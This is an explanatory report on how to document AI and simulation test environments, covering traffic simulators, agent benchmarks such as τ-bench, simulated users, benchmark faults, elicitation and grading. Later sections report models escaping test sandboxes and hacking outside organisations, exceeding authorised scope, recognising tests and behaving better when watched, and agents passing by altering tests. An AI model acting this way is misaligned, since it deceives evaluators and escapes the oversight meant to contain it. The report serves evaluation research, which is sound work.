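The same settings show how a pass rate depends on the distribution of a parameter. Suppose that 2,000 vehicles an hour arrive in each lane, that all drivers in a run keep the same time gap, and that a run passes if the lane can carry the traffic at 20 m/s. Runs then pass when the time gap is below about 1.29 s. If the tester draws the time gap uniformly from 1.0 to 1.5 s, 58% of runs pass. If the probability density falls linearly to zero at 1.5 s, making short gaps more common, 82% pass. If it rises linearly from zero at 1.0 s, 33% pass. All three distributions cover the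 same range, so a report that gave only the range would not show which one the tester used.

A breakdown of the pass rate by parameter value would help. In this example, every run with a time gap below 1.25 s passes, as do about 15% of evenly drawn runs above it. A city that knows how its drivers behave could use the breakdown to calculate its own average pass rate. More runs would not help, because with 1,000 runs the sampling error on a pass rate near 50% is about three percentage points, while the choice of distribution changes the result by 49 points.

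A full set of parameter values may not determine the outcome. Treiber and colleagues found that, for some combinations of inflow and bottleneck, simulated traffic could either flow freely or stay congested, depending on what had happened earlier on the road. For a small range of these combinations, three outcomes were possible. They therefore ran the model from three standard histories and described each one. The Project Flow entry does not describe the traffic on the road when a run begins.

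### From 500 metres to 800

In the invented history, the changelog records that about six weeks after launch, the controller's average reward on the real road was lower than the simulation had predicted, which led to a technical review. The reviewers considered revising the distributions of the driver parameters or lengthening the simulated road, which at 500 m might have been too short for stop-and-go traffic to develop. They compared the distributions with traffic data from 2019, judged them representative, extended the road to 800 m and retrained the controller. The gap between predicted and actual performance then appeared to close.

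An outsider could not check that decision, because it depends on distributions that the form doesn't include. An 800 m road may also be too short. Treiber and colleagues report that stop-and-go waves travel backwards along a road at about 15 km/h. At that speed, a wave leaves a 500 m road after two minutes and an 800 m road after just over three. Some of the stretches they simulated were 13 km long.

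In the form's answer on evaluation validity, Gilbert and colleagues report that the controller lost little performance when moved from a simulated 1,400 m ring road to the simulated freeway. This is some evidence that the controller tolerates a change of layout, but both roads are simulated, so it doesn't show how the controller would perform on a real one.

In the same history, the controller turns out to hold back diesel vehicles, which then divert through residential streets, and residents complain about noise and fumes. Elsewhere in the form, Gilbert and colleagues mention heavy vehicles with unusual acceleration as a group that may not fit the designers' assumptions. If every simulated vehicle accelerates like a car, the simulation results cannot reveal this problem, and readers would learn of the gap only from a plain statement that the model contains no lorries.

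### When the simulator is the task

Some simulators need much less description. Another entry in the appendix covers DeepMind's MuZero, which learned Go, chess, shogi and 57 Atari video games. Gilbert and colleagues describe its evaluation environment in one sentence, explaining that for games "the simulator is reality". A simulated game of Go is a real game, and its rules have no parameters to calibrate.

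The opponents still vary, though, so a win rate is an average over the opponents a program has faced, much as the traffic pass rate is an average over drivers. In 2016 MuZero's predecessor AlphaGo lost a game to the champion Lee Sedol after he played a move far outside the situations it had encountered before. Computing power also belongs in the description. When AlphaZero, a later program in the same line, played the chess engine Stockfish, expert players objected that AlphaZero had an unfair hardware advantage.

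### Standards from simulation research

Scientists who publish simulation studies have worked on this problem for longer. In 2006 the ecologist Volker Grimm and colleagues proposed the ODD protocol (Overview, Design concepts, Details) for models in which many individuals interact, such as animals in a forest or cars on a road. In the current version, from 2020, a description has seven elements in a fixed order: the model's purpose and the patterns used to judge it; its entities, variables and scales; its processes and their order; the design concepts; the starting state; the input data; and the submodels in full, including their parameters. ODD has a place for both the starting traffic and the merging rule in Project Flow, so a reader would notice their absence.

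Thomas Monks and colleagues followed in 2019 with STRESS, short for Strengthening the Reporting of Empirical Simulation Studies. It has 20 items, with versions for three types of simulation, and covers the experiment as well as the model. Researchers have to report every input parameter with its value or distribution, the sources of the data, the starting conditions, the run length, the number of runs, the method of random sampling, the software and hardware, and how to get the code. This list is a reasonable starting point for developers deciding what to include under the "etc." in Gilbert and colleagues' demand for simulator details.

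Fixed headings do not guarantee enough detail. By the 2020 revision, Grimm and colleagues acknowledged that many ODD descriptions still lacked the detail needed to rebuild the model without its code. Neither standard specifies how closely a model must match reality.

### Credibility rules for virtual vehicle tests

Vehicle regulators need more than a description of a simulation, because they have to decide whether a manufacturer may rely on it, a decision they call a credibility assessment. The manufacturer has to show that its virtual toolchain (the programs that simulate the vehicle, its sensors and the traffic) is good enough for how it is used. UN guidelines divide credibility into what the simulation can do, how closely it reproduces measured data, how sound its data and algorithms are, how competent its users are, and how well it suits the vehicle assessment it is used for.

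The UN's forum for vehicle rules adopted its first regulation for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that it takes effect about a month later. The regulation requires manufacturers to show that their simulations, track tests and road tests are credible. The Star's *UN adopts new driverless rules* (2026) describes an assessment of whether simulation models accurately reflect real conditions and reliably predict the system's behaviour.

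Manufacturers and authorities largely have to work out between them how accurate a simulator must be. In March 2026 a co-chair of the drafting group told the forum that the drafts relied less on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria than on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case (a structured argument with evidence) and monitoring on the road (session report in GlobalAutoRegs, *Automated Driving Systems*, 2026). The drafters also prepared a guidance document that covers simulation credibility and gives examples of suitable evidence. GlobalAutoRegs lists it for a UN working session in September 2026.

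The EU's 2022 regulation on automated driving systems goes further on one point. According to its preamble, it must set the parameters of the relevant traffic scenarios for manufacturers and authorities, as well as criteria for assessing results from virtual toolchains. The company whose product is being tested therefore does not choose *p*(θ) entirely on its own. The UN's rules on driver assistance, under which a human driver remains responsible, also have an annex on the credibility of virtual toolchains. Both texts are available on EUR-Lex.

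Manufacturers write this documentation for approval authorities, not the public, so it is not a reporting standard in the ordinary sense. But these rules require evidence that the simulator matches the real world, which ODD and STRESS mostly leave to the modeller's judgement.

### Whether success in a simulator carries over

An experiment from 2026 measured how often a simulated pass holds up in a real building. Zhan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SimVerity*, ran matching scenarios in a smart-home simulator called SimuHome and in an actual home, where a camera watched the lamps. They counted false clearances, cases in which the simulator passed a scenario that then failed in the home:

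false clearance risk = Pr(fail in the home | pass in the simulator)

Zhan and colleagues first checked that the camera could tell a lit lamp from an unlit one, and they discarded sessions in which dusk or midday light made this impossible.

The simulator passed all 240 lamp trials in the main calibration. In the home, the lamp was also in the right state in all 240 trials once it had settled. But at the early check, a fraction of a second after the command, the camera showed the wrong state in 42 trials and the software reported the wrong state in 20. A check on whether the command was complete failed every time. All 42 camera failures occurred when a lamp was being switched off and was checked within a quarter of a second of the command.

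Zhan and colleagues used lamps rather than heaters because a lamp that is slow to turn off does no harm. Other mismatches lasted longer. When someone switched on a television from outside the system, the software kept reporting its old state for around 160 seconds or more in the two cleanest measurements. The timing of a check also matters within a simulator. Zhan and colleagues cite a SimuHome result in which a three-second delay before scoring raised one agent's success at changing the lights from 44% to 62%. Developers therefore need to report when the check happens, along with the other parameters.

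Settled lamps had no failures in 240 independent trials, but the exact 95% interval for the failure rate still reaches 1.5%, and repeated trials in one home are not independent samples of homes in general. Two other sites, an office and another home, also had no failures of completion, reported state or settled state in 200 trials. The lamp software at those sites reports a change only after the device has confirmed it, so those results are better evidence about the software than about simulators.

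Zhan and colleagues checked SimuHome against a second simulator, S5-HES. The two gave the same result on every case that both could evaluate, including the ones that failed in the home, so their agreement added no independent evidence. S5-HES advances in steps of a tenth of a second and therefore could not evaluate short-delay checks in 40 of 160 trials. Its rate of failures on camera was slightly lower, 21 in 120 against 30 in 160, only because it skipped those trials. A reader who didn't know the step length might have taken S5-HES for the more reliable simulator.

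Zhan and colleagues predicted the failures more successfully. From 586 calibration trials, they estimated a risk for each combination of check, action and device path as (*k* + ½)/(*n* + 1), where *k* is the number of failures among *n* cleared trials. They then froze the estimates and forecast the results on a path they had not yet measured physically, in which a door sensor switches on a lamp. The passes tested here came from the home's own software running with virtual devices, not from SimuHome.

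In all eleven sessions (132 trials), the forecasts beat a baseline that ignored the type of check. Lighting was controlled in the last eight sessions, and in seven of them, a plain table of each device's measured delays beat the forecasts. The table's mean squared error was 0.034, compared with 0.088 for the frozen estimates. Measurements of the particular devices therefore predicted better than a general pattern did, at least in steady conditions. All of this evidence on prediction comes from one home.

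### What a simulated result can support

*AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026) proposes a rule for how much a developer may claim on evidence like this. It describes a test apparatus in eight parts, *S* = (*U*, *E*, *B*, *C*, *M*, *I*, *A*, *R*): the system under test, the model of its environment, the boundary of the experiment, the inputs the experimenter can vary, the monitoring, the means of intervening, the preserved evidence, and the remaining risk.

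In one example, a warehouse robot's real controller and gripper work with a simulated warehouse. The object positions and artificial delays belong to *C*, where a report would state its parameter ranges. *R* includes contact with people, which the simulation does not represent, and untested combinations of delays. The record of each run is as important as the description of the apparatus. For instance, even a complete log of forces may not support a claim about safe contact without the gripper's calibration file.

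By their account, a simulator on its own allows low-risk exploration with repeatable variation, but a developer also needs evidence on calibration, uncertainty and transfer to show anything about the real world. Their weakest-link rule limits a claim about deployment to the strength of the weakest kind of evidence it requires. They give the hypothetical example of a robot that passes a large suite of simulated tests but makes unsafe contact on real hardware, because the simulation assumed an idealised gripper and perfectly steady timing. Another million simulated runs would not raise the limit. An average grade, such as the one Reuel and colleagues gave to benchmarks, would let the number of runs compensate for the missing check on the gripper.

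Under this rule, someone must still decide which kinds of evidence a claim requires, and a developer has an interest in keeping that list short. The choice would be fairly easy for the Project Flow controller. A claim that it will smooth traffic on State Route 24 requires evidence that the simulated drivers resemble the real ones, but the form contains only an assurance that someone calibrated the simulated drivers.

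## Describing test environments for language-model agents

A language-model agent is a model that works on a task over many steps, calling tools and reading the results. Its test environment often combines real software, such as a working database or code repository, with simulated people, such as a customer or colleague played by another language model. A description of the environment therefore has to cover the task, the starting files, the tools and permissions, network access, the limits on time and tokens (the short pieces of text that models read and write), the success check, and any simulated people.

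### One episode, step by step

τ-bench is a benchmark of customer-service tasks, 115 for a shop and 50 for an airline. Suppose that a simulated customer wants a one-way flight from New York to Seattle. Italics mark the settings that can change the score.

The test software first loads *the starting database* of flights, customers and bookings. If a booking from the previous episode is still there, the agent may find the flight full or the task already done. The agent then receives *the airline's rules*, *the tools and their versions*, and *its permissions*, such as whether it may change a booking.

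The customer model receives its instructions and opens the conversation. The agent has to find out the date, the budget and the payment method. The difficulty depends on how much the customer model reveals without being asked.

The agent searches for flights. A search may time out, so the result depends on *how often the tools fail* and *whether the agent may retry*. *The format of the data* can also matter, since some agents fail when a date or field name looks different. The agent proposes a flight, the customer accepts or objects, and the conversation continues until one of them ends it or the agent reaches *the limit on steps, tokens or time*. The tester has to decide *whether an episode that reaches the limit counts as a failure*.

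Finally, the software compares the database with the expected final state and searches the agent's replies for the required information. τ-bench counts the episode as a success only if both checks pass. An agent will fail if it solves the problem in a valid way that the task's writer did not foresee.

### The simulated customer

The simulated customer, like the traffic simulator, has parameters that affect the score: its model and version, prompt, set of personas, sampling settings (which control how random its replies are), and rules on what it may reveal.

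In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) kept GPT-4o as the agent on τ-bench's 115 retail tasks and changed only the model that simulated the customer. They ran each combination three times.

| Model playing the customer | Agent's success rate (± standard deviation) |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 67.0% ± 3.3 |
| GPT-4o | 67.8% ± 1.2 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 71.3% ± 1.9 |
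| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.9% ± 3.5 |

The gap of nearly nine points between the two Claude models is about three standard errors, so it is probably real, but it is the largest of six possible comparisons and may overstate the typical effect. Seshadri and colleagues could not tell whether Sonnet 4.5 was a more capable customer or had seen the tasks in training. Naous and colleagues found a bigger effect, moving one assistant's score by 17.2 points by swapping the simulated user (cited in Liu, He and colleagues, 2026, *Disclosure-Gated User Simulation for Companion-Agent Evaluation*).

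Seshadri and colleagues then replaced the simulated customer with real people on 18 tasks. They had sorted the tasks by how often the agent succeeded in five runs with the simulated customer, and took three tasks from each of six levels (0%, 20%, and so on up to 100%), so the average simulated success rate was 50%. With participants in the United States, the agent succeeded 45.2% of the time. The overall averages were fairly close, but the rates at individual levels differed by an average of 15.1 points. With people, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks it had always failed with the simulated customer, and 39.0% of the time on tasks with a simulated success rate of 60%.

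Part of the difference on the hardest tasks may come from how the team selected them. An agent with a 20% chance of success on a task will fail five runs in a row about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33), so some tasks at the 0% level were probably easier than they looked. A new set of simulated runs on the same tasks would show how much of the difference this explains.

The simulated customer also represented some people better than others. The agent succeeded on 50.6% of tasks for speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% for speakers of African American Vernacular English. Results for the first group differed from the simulated results by an average of 11.7 points, and results for the second by 20.3. Deployers cannot see this disparity if a report describes its simulated users only as "customers".

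Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, ran a larger comparison, with 451 people and 31 simulated users on all 165 τ-bench tasks. They found that simulated customers were too cooperative, gave complete information too early, and seldom pushed back when the agent made a mistake. Zhou and colleagues call this an "easy mode" that raises agents' success rates above the rates with real people. They combine six measures into an index from 0 to 100:

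USI = (*D*₁ + *D*₂ + *D*₃ + *D*₄ + 100(1 − ECE) + Eval) / 6

The four *D* terms measure how closely the simulated user matches people in communication style, sharing of information, requests for clarification, and reactions to errors. ECE is the average difference in the agent's success rate between simulated and real users, across levels of task difficulty. Eval measures how closely the simulated user's ratings of the agent match people's ratings. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. Zhou and colleagues got a score of 92.7 when they compared groups of people with one another.

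The components are more useful than the total. As a simulated user, GPT-4o scored 31.5 on communication style, against 87.4 for people, but its ECE was 0.096, close to the 0.081 between groups of people. It therefore sounded unlike a real customer but produced fairly realistic success rates. DeepSeek-V3.1 had a higher total than GPT-4o but a worse ECE, 0.119. A developer who wants to estimate success rates should publish the ECE for its simulated user. One who wants to measure customer satisfaction needs the comparison of ratings, since a simulated user can misjudge the agent, as GPT-5.1 did when it overrated the agent by 18% of the rating scale.

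### What the simulated user may reveal

Liu and colleagues give the fullest specification of a rule for when a simulated user reveals sensitive material. They test companion agents, which hold personal conversations. Each simulated user has a persona with a list of things it might say, marked as surface facts, feelings or deep vulnerabilities, and five ordered gates control access to them. The agent opens a gate by accurately reflecting the user's feelings and closes one by lecturing, while unrequested advice has no effect. Without such a rule, an agent can score well just by asking many questions.

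They ran 12 companion agents with 100 personas in seven versions of the environment, for a total of 8,400 conversations. When they prompted GPT-5.1 to play the user, every score rose but the ranking of the agents barely changed. When they instead removed each persona's gate information from the simulator's training data, the ranking changed more than it did in a rerun with a new seed, but the individual scores showed no detectable change. Anyone who replaces a simulated user should therefore report the effect on both scores and ranks. The version that Liu and colleagues released correlates at 0.993 with the benchmark's published leaderboard, but the leaderboard itself relies on simulated users, so the correlation is evidence of consistency, not realism. The benchmark's original description covered the disclosure rule in about 400 words, too few for anyone to rebuild it.

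Published measures of simulator quality may also fail to detect important faults. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) tested whether four existing evaluation suites could detect deliberate changes to simulated users. None detected a simulated user altered to give a selected agent more favourable feedback, although the change shifted the agents' scores and ranks. Because language models sometimes favour their own output, a developer should state whether the simulated user comes from the same model family as the agent under test.

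### What the Agentic Benchmark Checklist found

Even with a realistic customer, an episode can produce the wrong score if the task or the success check is faulty. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) presents a three-part Agentic Benchmark Checklist for finding such faults.

The ten items on task validity concern whether an agent can solve the task if, and only if, it has the ability the benchmark is supposed to measure. Some cover tool versions, limits on how often an agent may call an outside service, interruptions, clean-up between tasks, keeping the agent from accessing the answers, and whether the environment stays frozen after release. The rest cover checking the answers and the setup, writing a program that solves each task to prove the task solvable, and investigating odd results in trial runs.

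Outcome validity concerns whether passing the check means that the agent succeeded. The items depend on the type of check. For text matching, they cover correct answers that are worded differently and agents that list every possible answer. For software tests, they cover the quality of the tests and how much of the program they exercise. A check that compares final states should accept every valid outcome and also test for changes the agent was not supposed to make. If a language model is the grader, there should be evidence that it grades accurately.

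The last 13 items cover reporting. Zhu and colleagues want benchmark creators to publish the data and test software, guard against contamination, define the ability they measure, estimate the effect of known faults, and report statistical uncertainty and baselines.

Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks. Seven had problems with task validity, seven with outcome validity, and all ten with reporting. Eight came with no acknowledgement of weaknesses in their design or implementation. The table lists the faults they measured or cited from earlier work, ending with their own benchmark, CVE-Bench.

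| Benchmark and task | Fault | Effect on scores |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified: fixing software bugs | Tests missed some wrong fixes | 24% of the top 50 leaderboard positions were wrong |
| τ-bench airline: customer service | Doing nothing passed the deliberately impossible requests | An agent that returned empty replies scored 38% |
| SWE-Lancer: freelance programming jobs | Agents could alter the tests | A score of 100% was possible without completing a job |
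| KernelBench: code for graphics chips | Tests varied the numbers in the input but not its shape or layout | Correctness overstated by about 31 points |
| WebArena: using websites | Loose text matching and an unvalidated model as grader | Scores overstated by 1.4% to 5.2% |
| OSWorld, Chrome tasks: operating a browser | Live websites changed, breaking 13 of 46 tasks | One agent's score understated by 28 points |
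| CVE-Bench: finding and using security flaws | Some checks passed without a successful attack | Scores overstated by up to 33 points |

On τ-bench's airline tasks, an agent that returned empty replies scored higher than one built on GPT-4o. Running such an agent takes a few minutes and would have exposed the problem, so a do-nothing score is among the most useful baselines a report can include.

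OSWorld's broken tasks are more worrying for a safety evaluation than most of the other faults. If they make a model look weaker than it is, a developer may release it without detecting a dangerous ability.

Zhu and colleagues based the checklist partly on known faults in popular benchmarks and then applied it to some of the same benchmarks, so the high rate of problems they found is not independent evidence that the checklist works. Their repairs to CVE-Bench during its development are better evidence that it helps. In one case, agents kept passing a check in trial runs, which led the team to a bug in the environment. Fixing the bug lowered success rates by 10%.

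τ-bench has a partial repair. A team led by Cuadron found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, and Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, used only the other 26. Accuracy rose clearly on this smaller set. Zhou and colleagues, however, used the original tasks in their 2026 study, which was reasonable because people and simulated users faced the same ones. A score on "τ-bench airline" may therefore refer to either 50 tasks or 26, and the smaller set widens the 95% margin near a score of 50% from about 14 points to 19. A developer should also rerun the do-nothing agent on the 26 tasks.

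OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement gives a score of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, at roughly 40 minutes per task. Including the time was helpful, but readers can't tell from a new version number alone whether the tasks still depend on live websites. For any benchmark in the table, a model report should state which release the tester used and whether the known fault was still present.

### Repeated runs

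An agent may pass a task on one run and fail it on the next with every reported setting unchanged. Rabanser and colleagues measured this variation for 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on τ-bench and GAIA, a set of general tasks involving web browsing and file handling. They ran each task five times and, where possible, set the temperature to zero, which removes deliberate randomness from word choice. Results still varied because of small differences in how the hardware did the calculations.

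They calculate consistency from the share of runs *p̂*ₜ in which the agent passes task *t*:

*C* = (1/*T*) Σ (2*p̂*ₜ − 1)²

*T* is the number of tasks. An agent that passes the same seven of ten tasks every time has *C* = 1. An agent that passes each task with a probability of 0.7 has the same average score, but its expected *C* over five runs is about 0.33. A deployer can keep the first agent away from the three tasks it fails, but can't do the same for the second, which may fail any of the ten.

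A report also has to give the number of runs per task, since *C* depends on it. For a task with true success probability *p* and *K* runs, the expected value of *C* is (2*p* − 1)² + 4*p*(1 − *p*)/*K*. For an agent that succeeds half the time on every task, this is 0.2 with five runs per task and approaches 0 as the number of runs increases. With one run per task, every agent scores 1.

The way a tester combines attempts can change the headline result even more. If an agent has a 70% chance of success on each independent attempt, it succeeds at least once in five attempts 99.8% of the time, but succeeds in all five only 17% of the time. The at-least-once rate suits a question about whether a model can ever do something dangerous, while the all-five rate is closer to what a business needs from an unsupervised agent.

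Rabanser and colleagues found low consistency in all 15 models. Overall reliability improved only a little over 24 months of releases, even as accuracy rose, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. They also reworded the instructions, changed data formats, and made tools fail with a probability of 0.2. Most models coped well with the failures and format changes, but they differed widely in how much rewording affected them, so the exact wording of a task belongs in the report.

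The study covers two benchmarks with one scaffold for each, so other setups could give different results. Its main implication for reporting still holds. Measuring consistency takes more than one run, so a developer should publish the number of runs and passes for each task. In *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), Princeton researchers drew on this work to ask NIST, the US standards institute, to recommend reporting the variation between runs, the effects of rewording and changed conditions, and full transcripts. In τ-bench transcripts, they had found that the most common rule violations were wrong charges and refunds, which a final score would not show.

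### METR's example protocol

Version 0.1 of an example protocol from METR (2024), a research organisation that tests AI models, shows one way to describe limits, runs and checks. METR wrote it for tests of whether a model could carry out harmful tasks on its own. Its risk thresholds are specific to that purpose, but most of the structure would suit any agent test.

Developers may use a public set of tasks to improve prompts, tools and training, and then run the model on a separate, mostly private set. METR's documentation records how much human labour each task takes, and the token budget should be worth at least twice the cost of that labour. For an eight-hour task at $50 an hour, the agent gets at least $800 of computing. A reader can then judge whether an agent failed because it lacked the ability or because it ran out of budget.

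METR bases the number of runs on the conclusion the developer wants to support. For example, a developer may want to be 95% confident that a model falls below a danger threshold. If the confidence interval includes the threshold after one run of every task, the developer either runs every task again or treats the model as above the threshold. Repeating the runs until the interval falls below the threshold raises the risk of wrongly concluding that the model is below it, so METR requires a correction for early stopping. A report should state the stopping rule and when the developer chose it.

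The tester then reads the transcript of every run that scored below the maximum, to find out whether the task, the scoring, the infrastructure or the scaffold caused the failure. The tester also checks that success rates rise as tasks get easier. These checks might well have caught OSWorld's broken pages. They are less likely to catch the faults in τ-bench and SWE-Lancer, which let agents pass without doing the work, so it makes sense to read a sample of successful transcripts as well.

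To produce one overall score, METR sorts tasks into levels by how long they take a person, from a few minutes up to 256 hours, and adds up the success rates at each level to get *L*. The horizon in hours is *H* = 4ᴸ/60. In one of METR's hypothetical examples, an agent passes 94% of the tasks that take several minutes and none that take a week, and its horizon is 1.7 hours. In another, an agent passes 70% of the several-minute tasks and 30% of the week-long ones, and its horizon is 2.8 hours. Reports should give the success rate for each level beside *H*, because *H* alone does not show the second agent's many failures on short tasks.

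### Network access and isolation

Network access can change what a test measures. An agent with open access may find a published solution, while one without it may be unable to install a program the task requires. Live websites also make an environment hard to reproduce. A report should state whether the agent had open network access, access only to approved sites, or none, and whether anything the agent could reach changed during testing.

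Isolation also affects people outside the test. According to ABC News' *Anthropic says its AI models escaped test and hacked 3 organizations* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI both disclosed in July 2026 that their models had left test environments and hacked outside organisations. Readers of a model report now have good reason to ask whether software enforced the boundary or the developer only told the agent to respect it, whether the agent had working passwords or keys, who monitored the runs, and whether the agent tried to exceed its permissions. A developer can answer in general terms without publishing addresses or configurations that would help an attacker.

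OpenAI has since built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised scope. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol exceeded its scope 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra 0% of the time. How well these results predict behaviour in real work depends on how closely the test resembled Astra's training and whether Astra detected that it was being tested.

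### Signs that the model recognised the test

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use. Suppose it recognises the test in 60% of runs and never misbehaves in those, but misbehaves in 10% of the others. The measured misbehaviour rate would be 4%, while the rate in real use could be 10%. Developers should therefore publish the share of runs in which the model showed signs of recognising the test, how they looked for those signs, and the results with and without those runs.

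OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses the term "verbalized metagaming" for behaviour that includes a model reasoning in writing about how it will be graded or rewarded. OpenAI treats this behaviour in evaluations separately from its occurrence in training. Six days after publishing the card, OpenAI revised the alignment section to clarify which evaluations it had constructed after training. It also added that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings, and that readers should consider this absence alongside the findings on evaluation awareness.

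If runs are split by whether the model showed signs of recognising the test, the group without signs may still include runs in which it knew. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5's awareness of being evaluated was significant and not always verbalised. The two groups can also differ in how realistic their scenarios are, because a model is more likely to recognise the least realistic ones, perhaps from clues such as an overly polite simulated customer.

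In one earlier case, Anthropic decided that splitting the results would not make them usable. The system card for Claude Haiku 4.5, in a passage quoted by Willison (2025), explains why the company left out full results from a set of extreme scenarios involving blackmail, attempted murder and framing someone for financial crimes. The model had shown clear signs of recognising all three scenarios. Because the set consisted of many similar variants of these three, Anthropic expected that the model also knew it was being tested in runs where it did not mention a test. This explanation lets readers distinguish omitted results from a test that the company never ran.

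## Reporting how the model was run and scored

Two testers can give the same model the same questions in the same environment and still report different scores, because each decides how to run the model and grade its answers. A report has to record those decisions in enough detail for an outside assessor to repeat the run. The invented entries below show how much detail that takes.

| Detail | Too vague | Enough to repeat the run |
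|---|---|---|
| Model version | "Model X" | Checkpoint of 3 March; customers get the checkpoint of 20 March |
| Safeguards | "Research configuration" | Input and output filters off, refusal training unchanged |
| Prompt | "Standard prompt" | Full text in an appendix, including the system prompt |
| Sampling settings | "Defaults" | Temperature 1.0, high reasoning effort |
| Scaffold | "With tools" | Named software and version, with a command line and no web access |
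| Token budget | "Generous" | 10 million tokens per attempt, counting input, output and reasoning; unfinished attempts fail |
| Attempts and metric | "Pass rate" | Five attempts per item, score averaged over all attempts |

The same checkpoint (a copy of the model's weights saved at one point in training) can perform differently depending on which company runs it. *Best Practice*, from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, warns that providers may allow different input lengths or store the weights at lower precision. A report should therefore name the provider as well as the model version.

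Safeguards affect the score whenever a model refuses, as Fable 5's two GPQA Diamond scores showed. If the tester leaves out refused questions, a model that refuses 60 of 100 and gets 30 of the other 40 right scores 75%, instead of the 30% it would score if refusals counted as wrong. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a set of biosecurity tasks for agents, corrects its scores for refusals and marks a result as low-confidence if the model refused at least half of the samples. This mark is useful because the questions a model agrees to answer may be easier than the ones it refuses.

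The score also depends on the rule for combining repeated attempts. Counting a question as passed if any of five attempts succeeds raises the score, as it does for agents, while requiring a majority can lower it. A model with a 40% chance of answering correctly on each independent attempt gets at least three of five right only 32% of the time.

### What a larger budget does to a score

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, measured how much scores depend on the token budget and the number of submissions. They ran six models on five benchmarks with unusually large budgets and allowed up to 999 answers per run. In half of the runs, the software reported to the model whether each answer was right, while in the rest it only confirmed that the answer had been saved.

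A token budget that is large enough for one benchmark can be much too small for another. On Humanity's Last Exam, raising the budget from the usual 64,000 tokens to 5 million added 11.9 points on average. On FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, going from 1 million to 10 million tokens added 11.7 points, although the sample contained only 12 problems. On HealthBench, which tests medical conversations, the gain was only 0.3 points.

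Repeated submissions added 25.2 points on Humanity's Last Exam with feedback and 9.3 points without it. The 9.3-point gain partly reflects the scoring rule, because McFadyen and colleagues counted a run as a success if any of its submissions was correct, even though the model had no feedback showing which one. A user without feedback would have to pick the right answer from the list. When they counted only the first or the last submission, success rates without feedback fell on most benchmarks.

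The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) wants evaluators to publish a curve of score against token budget. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, if the curve is still rising when the test stops, the score is only a lower bound. On AISI's cybersecurity tasks, the length of task that leading models could complete 80% of the time rose from about 2 hours to 14 when the budget increased from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million.

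Such a curve need not cost more than its most expensive point. If the tester records how many tokens each run had used when it first succeeded, the same runs give the score at every smaller budget:

score at budget *t* = (runs that succeeded within *t* tokens) / (all runs)

This assumes the model would have worked the same way under a smaller limit. McFadyen and colleagues call a curve nearly level when its growth at the largest budget is below one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens. By that measure, all six models were still improving on Terminal-Bench at 10 million tokens.

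A developer who can't give a model a large budget should at least report the limit and what happens when a run reaches it. *COMPOSITE-Stem* (2026), a benchmark of scientific tasks, allowed agents ten turns and counted a run as a failure if it had produced no answer by then.

### Accounting for elicitation

Elicitation is the prompting, tools, sampling and fine-tuning that testers use to bring out what a model can do. A test of typical use needs only a short description of elicitation. The tester uses the settings that customers get and lists them so that readers can compare them with their own setup.

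A test of the upper limit of a model's ability needs a much fuller account, because developers use it to argue that the model can't do something dangerous even when a skilled person is using it. A low score supports that argument only if the testers tried hard to raise it. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* refers to research in which elicitation improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would have. The techniques it lists include prompts that break a task into steps, access to a command line, choosing the best of several answers, and having copies of the model criticise each other. AISI's researchers record the attempts that failed as well as those that worked. A public report should do the same, since a reader who sees only the final setup can't tell how many others the testers tried.

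The International Network asks evaluators to log what they changed in each round of adjustment, why, and how the results changed. If the last three rounds each added several points, a fourth would probably have added more, so the final score is a poor estimate of the model's limit. The score is a more believable estimate if ten quite different approaches all left it unchanged.

The log also helps readers spot a score that is too high. Suppose testers try 20 prompts on the same 100 questions, and every prompt gives the model an independent 50% chance of answering each question correctly. The best of the 20 will score about 59% on average, by luck. If the testers then run that prompt on 100 new questions, they should expect a score of 50%.

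The International Network wants evaluators to adjust the setup on one set of items and report the score on another. As a starting point, it suggests 2 to 5 items for exploration, 70–80% of the items for tuning and 20–30% for the final score, though it adds that the absolute numbers matter more than the percentages. Splitting a small benchmark this way makes the final score considerably less precise. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, so the final score would rest on 40 to 60 of them, with a margin of error of roughly 13 to 15 points near a score of 50%. A report should state how the testers split the items, because a developer who wants a narrower margin has a reason to skip the split.

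### How far graders err

For human graders, a report should give the marking criteria, the graders' qualifications, and whether they knew whose answers they were marking. If the grader is a model, ISED asks for its version, its prompt, and how extensively people checked its decisions. In both cases, readers also need to know how often the grader agreed with independent experts on a sample of the answers.

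METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) shows how much automated scoring and expert review can disagree. SWE-bench Verified uses software tests to decide whether a model has fixed a bug. METR asked four maintainers of three of the benchmark's projects to review 296 AI-written fixes without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. The test pass rate was about 24 percentage points higher than the rate at which the maintainers would have accepted the fixes.

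That figure includes an adjustment. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written fixes that their projects had already accepted, and accepted only 68% of them this time, so METR divided the acceptance rate for AI-written fixes by 0.68. Without this adjustment, the gap is 35 points. With only 47 fixes, the 68% could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 80%, and METR's error bars don't include this uncertainty.

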